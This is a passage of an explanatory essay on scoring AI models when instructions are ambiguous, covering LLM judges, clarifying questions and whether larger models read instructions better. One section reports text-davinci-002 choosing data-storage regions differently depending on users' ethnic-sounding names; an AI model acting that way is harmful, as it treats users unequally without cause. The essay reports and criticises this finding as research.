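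- If the designer knows which 300 they are, the 35 disagreements on clear instructions must be mistakes, so the true score is between 87 and 96.5 per cent. This is the *partition bound*. One way to find the 300 is to rank items by how much annotators agree and set a threshold.

The method detects only unreasonable readings, such as booking a Tuesday in March. Models that always take the 16th, always take the 9th or toss a coin all get full marks, though Ana wants one particular day. A yes-or-no question like the one about William can't distinguish between models at all if both answers are valid. The score also depends on how many readings are on the list, since each one gives a model another way to be correct. A designer from Glasgow who never thinks of the 9th will leave it off the list and still mark it wrong.

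### What a forced choice hides

Asking annotators for one label per item is a poor way to find out which readings they would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this *forced choice* with a *response set*, in which annotators mark every answer they find reasonable. The paper studies language models used as judges, which rate other models' responses in place of people. Designers usually check such a judge by counting how often it agrees with people's forced choices.

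Suppose 100 people see a booking for the 9th and say whether it does what Ana asked. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 40 think only "no" is, and 30 think either is. If the last group all answer "no" when they have to choose, the forced choice gives 30 yes and 70 no. Now compare two model judges:

| Rater | Says yes if forced | Accepts "yes" | Accepts "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 60% | 70% |
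| Judge A | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 30% | 70% |

Suppose Judge A accepts exactly the answers people accept, but picks "yes" when it must choose one and both seem reasonable. Judge B never finds both answers reasonable. If they are scored on forced choices, where only one answer can be picked, B matches people perfectly and A is 30 points off. If they are scored on response sets, which include every answer found reasonable, A is the perfect match. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing how often people and the judge accept each answer, then adding up the squared differences, which gives 0 for A and 0.3², or 0.09, for B.

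The choice of question can also decide whether a reading counts as valid. A designer might count a booking as valid if at least half of the people accept it. A booking for the 9th would then qualify with response sets, where 60 per cent accept it, but not with forced choices, where 30 per cent pick it.

Experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models measured how well judges filtered out undesirable responses or estimated how common some property was. The judges that standard methods selected performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives an example in which one standard measure picked GPT-3.5 Turbo as the best judge of whether summaries were fluent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated more accurately how many summaries were fluent, and choosing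 GPT-3.5 Turbo instead made the estimate worse by 28 percentage points. In another example, on SNLI, the two measures compared picked the same judge.

These numbers depend on an assumption about which other answers the human raters would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values taken from the model judges. When a judge had rejected a summary's fluency in a forced choice, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the opposite answer ranged from 10 to 53 per cent, depending on the judge. The experiments therefore show that the standard check can select a bad judge, but how often it does so in practice depends on which answers people would accept.

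They mainly advise removing the forced choice where possible, by adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters exactly when to use it. Otherwise, they recommend collecting response sets. If forced choices have already been collected, asking raters for both a forced choice and a response set on about 100 items recovers most of the missing information. If there is no budget even for that, KL divergence with the human distribution as p and the judge's as q was often the best of the remaining measures, and it did better than KL in the reverse order.

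### A model judge is one more annotator

A model judge tends towards certain readings, just as a Londoner or a Glaswegian does, and it applies them to the whole test. Human annotators chosen at random differ from each other, so their preferences partly cancel out. Suppose one judge rates every response on the invented test and always takes the majority reading of a split instruction. The model that takes the majority reading then scores 100 per cent, and the model that takes the minority reading scores 70. If the judge always takes the minority reading instead, the two scores are reversed.

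Running the judge several times doesn't fix this. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) studied how inconsistently model judges rate generated text, and averaging over repeated runs can reduce this inconsistency. But ten answers from a judge that counts from the current week, like ten answers from one Glaswegian, give little evidence of what Londoners would accept.

The judge may also have the same preferences as the model it rates, especially if the same company made both or they learned from similar text. A high score might then mean only that the two models choose the same Friday. A designer can check for this by giving the judge the original requests and recording which readings it chooses. Jha found that three judges agreed more often with crowd workers than with experts, which shows that such leanings exist, though the cause is unknown.

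A judge has less to interpret if someone gives it the answer. With a note that Ana meant the 16th, it only has to compare two dates. But the judges that Aruta and colleagues tested often disagreed with the experts even when given reference formulas, so a designer still has to check a sample of the judgments by hand.

### Asking the person who wrote the request

The person who wrote a request usually knows what she meant, so a designer can ask her. When Ana writes her message, she would also record the date she has in mind in a field the model can't see. A booking is correct if it matches that date.

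The sarcasm data in the 2025 contest come from a similar procedure. People wrote replies to imagined situations and rated how sarcastic they had meant to be, from 1 to 6. Four to six other people rated the same replies. Comparing the writers' ratings with the readers' can show how often readers misjudge the writer's intent, which is impossible with annotators' votes alone.

Scoring a reading against what the writer meant comes closest to what a user cares about, but the score partly depends on luck. If 60 per cent of writers mean the 16th and nothing in the message reveals which, no model can be right more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With 300 such messages, the score of a model that always books the 16th would typically differ from 60 per cent by about three points, depending on which writers were in the sample.

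The method also needs new data, because most of the people who wrote the requests in old datasets can't be contacted. Some never had a precise intention, like the person who wanted to know when the first Harry Potter film came out. A test designer can instead invent the intention. Dutta and colleagues did this with simulated users, each assigned one reading of a question, and AmbiBench, a 2022 test, fixes in advance which of several possible tasks is meant.

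A fairer test adds context that settles the matter and checks whether the model uses it. The designer could write two versions of Ana's message. In one, she needs the room for auditors who fly home on Sunday 11 October, so only the 9th is possible. In the other, the auditors arrive on Tuesday 13 October, so only the 16th is possible. A model earns a point only if it gets both versions right. A model that ignores the auditors and always books the 16th would be right on half of the messages but earn no points. One that picks between the two dates at random would earn a point on a quarter of the pairs.

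Designers should test added context on people before using it to test a model. In AmbiStory, the story endings shifted readers towards one meaning without making them agree more, though some endings were deliberately weak. If annotators still disagree about the date after reading about the auditors, the added context hasn't settled what the instruction means. In 2024, Guerdan and colleagues said that future research should develop tools for measuring how much added context reduces uncertainty.

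Context also changes the skill being tested. A model that works out the date from the auditors' flights has shown that it can use a clue, but many real messages contain none. The lists of requirements in SWE-Bench Pro raise the same problem.

### Giving credit for a question

If Ana's message gives no clue, the best response may be to ask her. A score has to reward this without rewarding a model that asks about everything. One way is to give 1 point for a right booking made without asking, 1 − c for a right booking made after asking, and 0 for a wrong booking, where c is the trouble the question causes Ana as a fraction of the trouble a wrong booking causes her.

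On a split instruction, the best guess is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Asking is therefore worthwhile if c is below 0.4. On a clear instruction, a question wastes c points. Suppose again that 60 per cent of writers mean the majority reading, and that a model always books correctly once it has an answer. Four ways of behaving would then score as follows on the invented test:

| Behaviour | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
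|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks, takes the majority reading | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Asks about every split instruction and no clear one | 98.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Asks about 80% of split instructions and 20% of clear ones | 95.7% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| Always asks | 95.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

The ranking depends on c, which varies with the situation. A question is a small burden to Ana if she is at her desk and a large one if she has just boarded a plane. The imperfect asker in the third row does better than the model that never asks only if c is below about 0.25. The comparison is realistic because most of the models Su and Cardie tested recognised 60 to 80 per cent of ambiguous questions and also flagged many clear ones.

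Dutta and colleagues' 2026 benchmark counts a whole conversation as failed if the model asks one needless question or makes one wrong assumption. GPT-5.4 therefore scored lower when instructed to ask whenever it noticed ambiguity, even though it made far fewer wrong assumptions. Its score would have risen sharply if the benchmark had counted only wrong assumptions.

The scorer also has to decide whether a question was needed and whether it was the right one. The answer to "Do you mean the 9th or the 16th?" settles what Ana meant, while the answer to "Which floor would you like?" may not matter to her. To tell such questions apart, the scorer needs a list of the possible readings, which is difficult to make.

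An assistant might also book the 16th and reply, "I've booked Friday 16 October. Tell me if you meant the 9th." If rooms are easy to change and Ana reads her messages, this is less trouble for her than a question and protects her almost as well. A program that only checks the date will score this the same as a guess made without telling her.

### Keeping only the clear items

The easiest solution is to delete the items on which annotators disagree. If the designer of the invented test could identify the 300 split instructions exactly, the remaining 700 would fairly measure how well each model reads clear instructions.

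Five annotators can't identify them exactly. They all choose the same reading of a 60/40 instruction with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9 per cent, so some 26 of the 300 would survive a rule that keeps only unanimous items. On about three of those, the key would have the minority reading. The four models from the invented test would score as follows under this rule and two of the other methods:

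| Model | Any valid reading | Writer's intention | Unanimous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the majority reading | 100% | 88.0% | 99.6% |
| Picks between the two readings at random | 100% | 85.0% | 98.2% |
| Always takes the minority reading | 100% | 82.0% | 96.8% |
| Takes the majority reading, but misreads 5% of clear instructions | 96.5% | 84.5% | 94.8% |

Filtering ranks the model that misreads clear instructions last, whereas the majority key ranked it second. It also hides nearly all the differences in how the models handle unclear requests. A model that asks Ana a sensible question and one that books a date without noticing the problem get the same score, because filtering removes her message from the test.

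Annotators also make mistakes, so a strict filter removes many clear items too. In the development sets of SNLI and MNLI, at least one of the five annotators dissented on more than 40 per cent of the pairs, though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a sizeable second group of raters on only about 20 per cent of the pairs they studied. OpenAI accepted this kind of loss of clear items when it built SWE-bench Verified, but its reviewers still let through dozens of faulty problems.

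For some subjects, removing every ambiguous question from a test would leave hardly anything useful. Guerdan and colleagues point out that many people regard judgments about harm and safety as inherently subjective. A designer testing these judgments can instead sort the questions by how much people agree on them and report two scores, using an ordinary answer key for the clear questions and a method that allows for several readings for the rest.

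## Do larger models read instructions more sensibly?

People who expect larger models to read instructions more sensibly usually rely on test scores. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Larger models match answer keys more often than smaller ones do.
2. An answer key records the sensible reading of each instruction.
3. Therefore larger models read instructions more sensibly.

The second premise is doubtful for a message like Ana's, where the answer key records only the date that most of a small group of annotators chose. The first premise can be tested by measurement, but this is hard because developers usually change a model's training along with its size. Three studies from 2020 to 2023 compared models of several sizes. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, but the results still help to separate the effects of size from those of training.

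### Six tasks with a hidden category

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, kept disagreement out of the answer key by deciding in advance what each instruction meant. Their test, AmbiBench, has six tasks. In each one, a person or a model reads a short sentence and answers X or Y, depending on whether the sentence has a certain feature. Every sentence has two features that could decide the letter, so the tasks form three pairs:

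- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the place is indoors or outdoors
- whether the sentence mentions a religious leader, and whether its pronoun is "he" or "she"
- whether the subject is a proper noun, and whether the sentence contains a negation

In one item, "The hawk is in the canyon" is labeled X and "The director is in the museum" is labeled Y. The reader must choose a label for "The hiker is in the meadow." If the label depends on the place, the answer is X, because a meadow is outdoors like a canyon. If it depends on the subject, the answer is Y, because a hiker is human like a director. The two examples fit both rules, so the reader can tell which one to use only from the instruction.

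Tamkin and colleagues wrote two versions of the instruction. One named the category, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains a proper noun and 'Y' otherwise." The other replaced the name with "category withheld". Each model received 720 prompts of each version. Each person received only one prompt, so nobody could learn from earlier items.

With the category withheld, people and many of the models got about half of the items right, as they would by guessing. The exception was negation, where people were right every time, although nothing in the prompt indicated that a "not" mattered more than whether the sentence named someone famous. They seem to have shared a default that happened to match the experimenters' choice. The same default would have made them wrong whenever the experimenters had chosen proper nouns. The score of 100 per cent therefore shows that people agreed with each other,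 and a model with the same default could get the same score.

Only fifty-one people seem to have taken this version, eight or nine for each category. Eight people who guess will all be right once in 256 times, so the chance of this happening in at least one of the six categories is roughly 2 per cent. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but a possible one.

When the category was named, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, OpenAI's largest models with human-feedback training, came close. The other models did much worse, so neither size nor this training was enough alone. They included OpenAI's smaller models with the training and two very large models without it, OpenAI's davinci (175 billion parameters) and AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion).

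This comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its models trained with human feedback, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that these models may also differ from the others in the amount and kind of training data.

### When the smaller model won

In another experiment, readers weren't told the category and had to infer it from examples. They saw 20 sentences in sequence and learned the correct letter after each answer. The two features varied independently, so each sentence after the first had an even chance of showing which feature mattered. After five sentences, there was only a 1 in 16 chance that the category was still ambiguous.

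Here text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants. But among the models without human-feedback training, curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, reliably beat the much larger davinci. Human-feedback training made curie worse and davinci far better. Among OpenAI's models, then, larger size helped only when combined with this training.

Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the best model superhuman, because people may tire or lose concentration over 20 sentences. All the models also fell well short of an ideal learner, which is always right once the examples are enough to identify the category. That learner has an advantage because it starts with only two possible features, while a person might also consider the sentence's length or first letter.

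The best models often couldn't name the category they were using. When Tamkin and colleagues asked for it after the 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 sometimes named the category correctly if it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but struggled with the others. A model can therefore act on the right reading without being able to tell the user what it is.

### Understanding "I have to work"

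When Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work", he means no, although he doesn't say so. An assistant that takes people literally would miss implicatures like this one.

In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. They completed each exchange once with "which means yes" and once with "which means no", and a model passed if it gave the correct version the higher probability. They couldn't get these probabilities from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they had those models answer yes or no. The table gives some of the results for prompts with no worked examples and with five.

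| Who answered | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million parameters) | 54.8% | 53.3% |
| OPT (13 billion) | 61.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | 54.2% | 65.4% |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion), instruction-tuned | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| text-davinci-001, instruction-tuned | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4, instruction-tuned | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| People, on average | 86.2% | |

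Without examples, BLOOM did no better than BERT, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters. With five examples, the very large models did better than BERT, but the 13-billion-parameter OPT did about as well as they did.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses, made a larger difference, but only when every training example had its own instruction. For Flan-T5, annotators had written only one instruction per dataset. A tuned and an untuned model from the AI company Cohere, both with 52 billion parameters, scored about the same without examples in the prompt. With one example, the tuned model reached 72.8 per cent and the untuned one 63.0.

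Scores improved more with size among the models tuned in this way than in any other group. Ruis and colleagues also think that size alone might be enough at a much larger scale than anyone had tried. Their results support a modest version of the first premise, in which larger models match the key more often if they have had the right training.

Five people judged each exchange, and on average a person disagreed with the answer key on 14 per cent of them. Some of these disagreements were over exchanges with more than one interpretation, and others revealed errors in the key. GPT-4 scored only about four points below the human average when given five examples, and it reached human level when prompted to reason step by step. A gap that small could arise because GPT-4 misread a few more exchanges than people did, or because it interpreted them in another defensible way.

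Ruis and colleagues could have raised everyone's score by removing the ambiguous exchanges, as an earlier implicature test did. They kept these exchanges because people often interpret such language easily, and the test was meant to compare people with models on it.

### More accurate, but further from people

ChaosNLI allows a more direct check of whether larger models read as people do, because its 100 labels per item show how people divided. Three of the models that Nie and colleagues tested came in a smaller and a larger version, with roughly three times as many parameters in the larger one. All had learned from the same NLI data. On the MNLI items, their accuracy against the new key and their Jensen-Shannon distance from the annotators were as follows:

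| Model | Accuracy, smaller | Accuracy, larger | Distance, smaller | Distance, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55.9% | 56.9% | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| XLNet | 58.9% | 61.9% | 0.307 | 0.312 |
| RoBERTa | 59.2% | 63.5% | 0.307 | 0.311 |

The larger version was more accurate in every pair, yet its probabilities were further from the shares of people who chose each label.

Overconfidence probably explains this. A model that was slightly better at picking the most popular label, but much more certain of it, would be more accurate and still score worse on distance.

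However, the differences in distance are small, and all three larger models were closer to people than their smaller counterparts on the SNLI items and in the task of choosing between two explanations. The result also depends on the measure. By KL divergence, the larger model was further from people in seven of the nine comparisons, though in one of them only very slightly.

So larger models did not consistently move away from how people read the text. They matched the key more often than smaller models in all nine comparisons, but in several of these, the higher match rate did not show whether they also captured people's readings better.

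### A more literal model by design

Newer models sometimes take instructions more literally than older ones because their developers trained them to. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* describes the 2025 model as trained to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which inferred more about what the user intended. Developers with prompts written for older models might have to spell out rules that those models used to guess. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* warns that GPT-4.1 can interpret unclear instructions literally, with unexpected results, and gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of an ambiguous instruction.

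Anthropic said something similar about its Claude 4 models. It had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and customers who liked the extra work that earlier models did unasked might have to request it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or "infer requests you didn't make", so a user who wants every section formatted a certain way should say so. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists literal instruction following among the differences between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6.

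The developers mostly use "literal" to mean that a model does what the prompt asks and no more. This is not quite the same as ignoring the speaker's evident purpose, as the assistant did when it sent an afternoon reminder at noon. Doing only what is asked may well be sensible for a company that sends the same carefully worded prompt thousands of times, but annoying for somebody typing a quick request.

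A more literal model can also look less capable than it is. Anthropic gives the example of a code review prompt that limits the report to serious problems. Opus 4.8 may find at least as many bugs as an older model but report fewer because it follows the restriction more faithfully. It would then score lower on a test that counts reported bugs.

A single model can vary in how literally it reads instructions. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 is particularly literal at its lower effort settings, which limit how much work goes into an answer. Changing the effort setting presumably doesn't change the number of parameters.

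Prompts can also change how a model handles unclear requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that when a user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. Developers who don't want that can add a prompt telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on. Ana might get a question about the date by default, but with the added prompt she might get a booking for the 16th and a note saying so.

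These are companies' descriptions of their own products, not measurements, and they compare newer models with older ones without giving the models' sizes. But they show that the preferred reading is partly a design choice. A test that rewards generous guesses about intent could rank GPT-4.1 below its predecessor even if both understood users equally well.

### Where do the extra points come from?

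If a larger model matches the answer key more often than a smaller one, whether it reads instructions more sensibly depends on which additional items it matches.

The second premise holds for items where everyone agrees on what the instruction means. If no competent reader would read the instruction differently, a model that gets it wrong has either misread it or failed to carry it out, so gains on these items rightly count as progress. The same is true of AmbiBench when the instruction names the category, because the experimenters chose the intended meaning and people almost always identified it.

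A model can score higher on AmbiBench's instruction test just by learning to answer with X or Y, without understanding the categories any better. Several models without human-feedback training lost points on that test by answering with something else. This explains only part of the difference between larger and smaller models, because in the 20-example test even the smallest models were using valid letters by the end and still did worse at finding the category.

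Strong models also have little room to improve on items that people agree about. The models tested on ChaosNLI in 2020 already got most of those items right, so a later model that scored many points higher on such a test had to gain most of those points on items that people disagree about.

If the key is mistaken, a better reader should lose points. Larger models might then be ahead only because they reproduce annotators' errors more closely, as seems to have happened with some image classifiers. ChaosNLI allows a partial check, because its new labels changed the majority answer on about a third of the MNLI items. The larger models led the smaller ones by 1.3, 3.7 and 3.5 points under the old key, and by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3 points under the new one. They also stayed ahead under the new key on the other two sets of items. BERT's lead on MNLI is small enough to be luck, but luck doesn't explain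 nine leads in the same direction. So the larger models' advantage didn't depend on the original annotators' mistakes, though it could still depend on mistakes that most of the 100 new annotators shared.

On items with two valid readings, a gain shows only that the model agrees with the majority more often. In the invented test of 1,000 instructions, a model that switches from picking a reading at random to always picking the majority reading gains 5.5 points. Another model would gain the same amount by correctly reading 55 clear instructions it had previously misread, and you couldn't tell the two improvements apart from the scores alone.

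Tamkin and colleagues give a practical example of an instruction with two readings. A user shows text-davinci-002 how to create storage space on Amazon's cloud service for two people with Japanese names, using Amazon's Japanese region for both. The user then asks for space for Margaret Richards. The examples fit both a rule that puts everything in Japan and a rule that puts each person's data near that person's home. The model sometimes followed one rule and sometimes the other, and it chose a region outside Japan far more often for white American names than for Greek or Indian ones. Nothing in the request justifies that difference. A test that used only American names could suggest that the model consistently stores data near home, and a test with Greek names could suggest that it consistently uses Japan.

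text-davinci-002 was nearly always right when given one more example, which used a name from the same group as the person in the request. It could use evidence about the user's intention, but without any, the result depended on its defaults.

Newer models still have this problem. In the 2026 conversations with simulated users, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as a model that never asks questions. GPT-5.4's results also changed with its instructions, although its size stayed the same.

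### Better reading, or the raters' habits?

Another possible explanation for larger models' higher scores on disputed items is that they have learned the labelers' habits, rather than become better at working out what people want. If the people who provide ratings for human-feedback training are similar to those who label the answer key, a model can learn their habits from the ratings and match them on the test.

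If a company hires raters in Glasgow, and they prefer bookings for the 16th, a larger model will probably learn this preference more reliably than a smaller one. It would then score higher than the smaller model if Glaswegians also label the test and lower if Londoners do, though in both cases it has learned nothing about Ana.

This explanation fits much of the evidence. Very large models without human-feedback training did badly on AmbiBench, and the best results on implicature came from models trained on many individual instructions. The model judges Jha tested also agreed with crowd workers more often than with experts. None of this tests the explanation directly. OpenAI hadn't released the training data for its models, so nobody outside the company could compare the people who rated its responses with the people who labelled the tests.

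Tamkin and colleagues noticed that some of OpenAI's training data combined instructions with worked examples, and suspected that a few of those instructions were ambiguous. To test what such data teaches, they trained davinci, which had no human-feedback training, on 272 items from four of the six AmbiBench tasks. On the two remaining tasks it caught up with text-davinci-002, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. A control version, trained on similar sentences in which only one feature varied, so that nothing was ambiguous, didn't improve.

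This result counts against the rival explanation, at least for AmbiBench. A program generated the letters in the training items, so davinci can't have picked up any rater's habits from them. It seems to have learned to use examples to work out which of two categories applied, and it did this with categories it had not trained on. But the result also weakens the case for size, because davinci had 175 billion parameters both before and after training on these items. The skill might not extend far beyond AmbiBench, since all six tasks have the same simple structure.

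Learning people's habits can be part of reading them well, and the rival explanation separates the two too sharply. If a Glaswegian moves to London and learns to book the 9th when a neighbour says "next Friday", she has become better at understanding her neighbours. A model that learns its users' conventions has improved in the same way. But if the raters' conventions differ from the users', a model that learns the raters' conventions will also score higher on a test labelled by people like the raters.

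### Does real ambiguity produce shared doubt?

Defenders can also argue that many disputed items do have a correct answer, in which case a model's extra points on them could come from answering correctly. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) makes an argument of this kind, though about the reliability of models and not their size.

Rhodes gave four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) conditions that software agents might have to obey, and asked whether each could be settled by a fixed check or needed judgment. A few lines of code can establish whether logs "are retained for twenty-four months", but not whether a "disclosure is adequate". The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with a kappa of at least 0.92, but kappa was only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance.

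The models gave confident and opposite answers about the regulatory conditions. GPT-4o tended to call for judgment where a check would do, while Llama tended to accept a check where judgment was needed. When Rhodes put the same condition inside a different neutral phrase, GPT-4o changed its answer on 44 per cent of the disputed conditions and 7 per cent of the clear ones, and Opus did so on 33 and 5 per cent. Rhodes argues that these results don't fit the explanation that the conditions are ambiguous and people would disagree about them too, because real ambiguity should make the models hedge, share the same doubts and stay consistent when only the wording changes.

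The absence of hedging is weak evidence because the instructions allowed only two labels as answers, so models with the same doubt had no way to express it.

People don't behave as Rhodes's argument predicts either. In the 2026 study that replaced captions with photographs, annotators who split three to two were still mostly fairly sure of their answers. A Londoner and a Glaswegian who read Ana's message will book different days, and both may be certain they understood it. Individual annotators also lean in different directions. One chose "neutral" much more often than another on the same pairs. We should therefore expect people to disagree confidently when a text has two valid readings and each reader notices only one.

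Changed answers are better evidence of error, since adding a neutral phrase shouldn't affect whether a condition needs judgment. But the pattern isn't consistent across models. Sonnet changed its answer about as often on clear conditions as on disputed ones, and Llama did so more often on clear ones. A changed answer also doesn't prove that a correct one exists. In the experiment about the meeting "moved forward two days", reading a few sentences beforehand changed which day people chose, although both days were valid.

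Rhodes also tried more detailed instructions, with a decision procedure and eight worked examples. Disagreement about the AI Act conditions fell by 31 percentage points. Across both sets of regulatory conditions, 71 conditions moved from dispute to unanimity, but the agreed answer was correct on only 58 per cent of these, so detailed instructions can evidently make models agree on a wrong answer. With a different set of eight equally correct examples, the agreed answer was right 76 per cent of the time.

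However, most of the "correct" answers for the regulatory conditions came from another language model. One person sorted 53 of the financial rules without seeing any model's answer, and the models disagreed about these to a similar extent. But a single annotator can't show whether people would agree with each other, and we would need to know that before calling the disagreement a mistake.

Rhodes concludes that the problem "does not dissolve with scale", which would count against the claim that larger models read instructions better. The evidence is one additional model, which reasons before answering and accepted a fixed check for 92 per cent of the agent rules that needed judgment. But this model has 14 billion parameters, fewer than Llama's 70 billion. As Rhodes acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, the experiment tests whether deliberation helps, not whether greater capability does.
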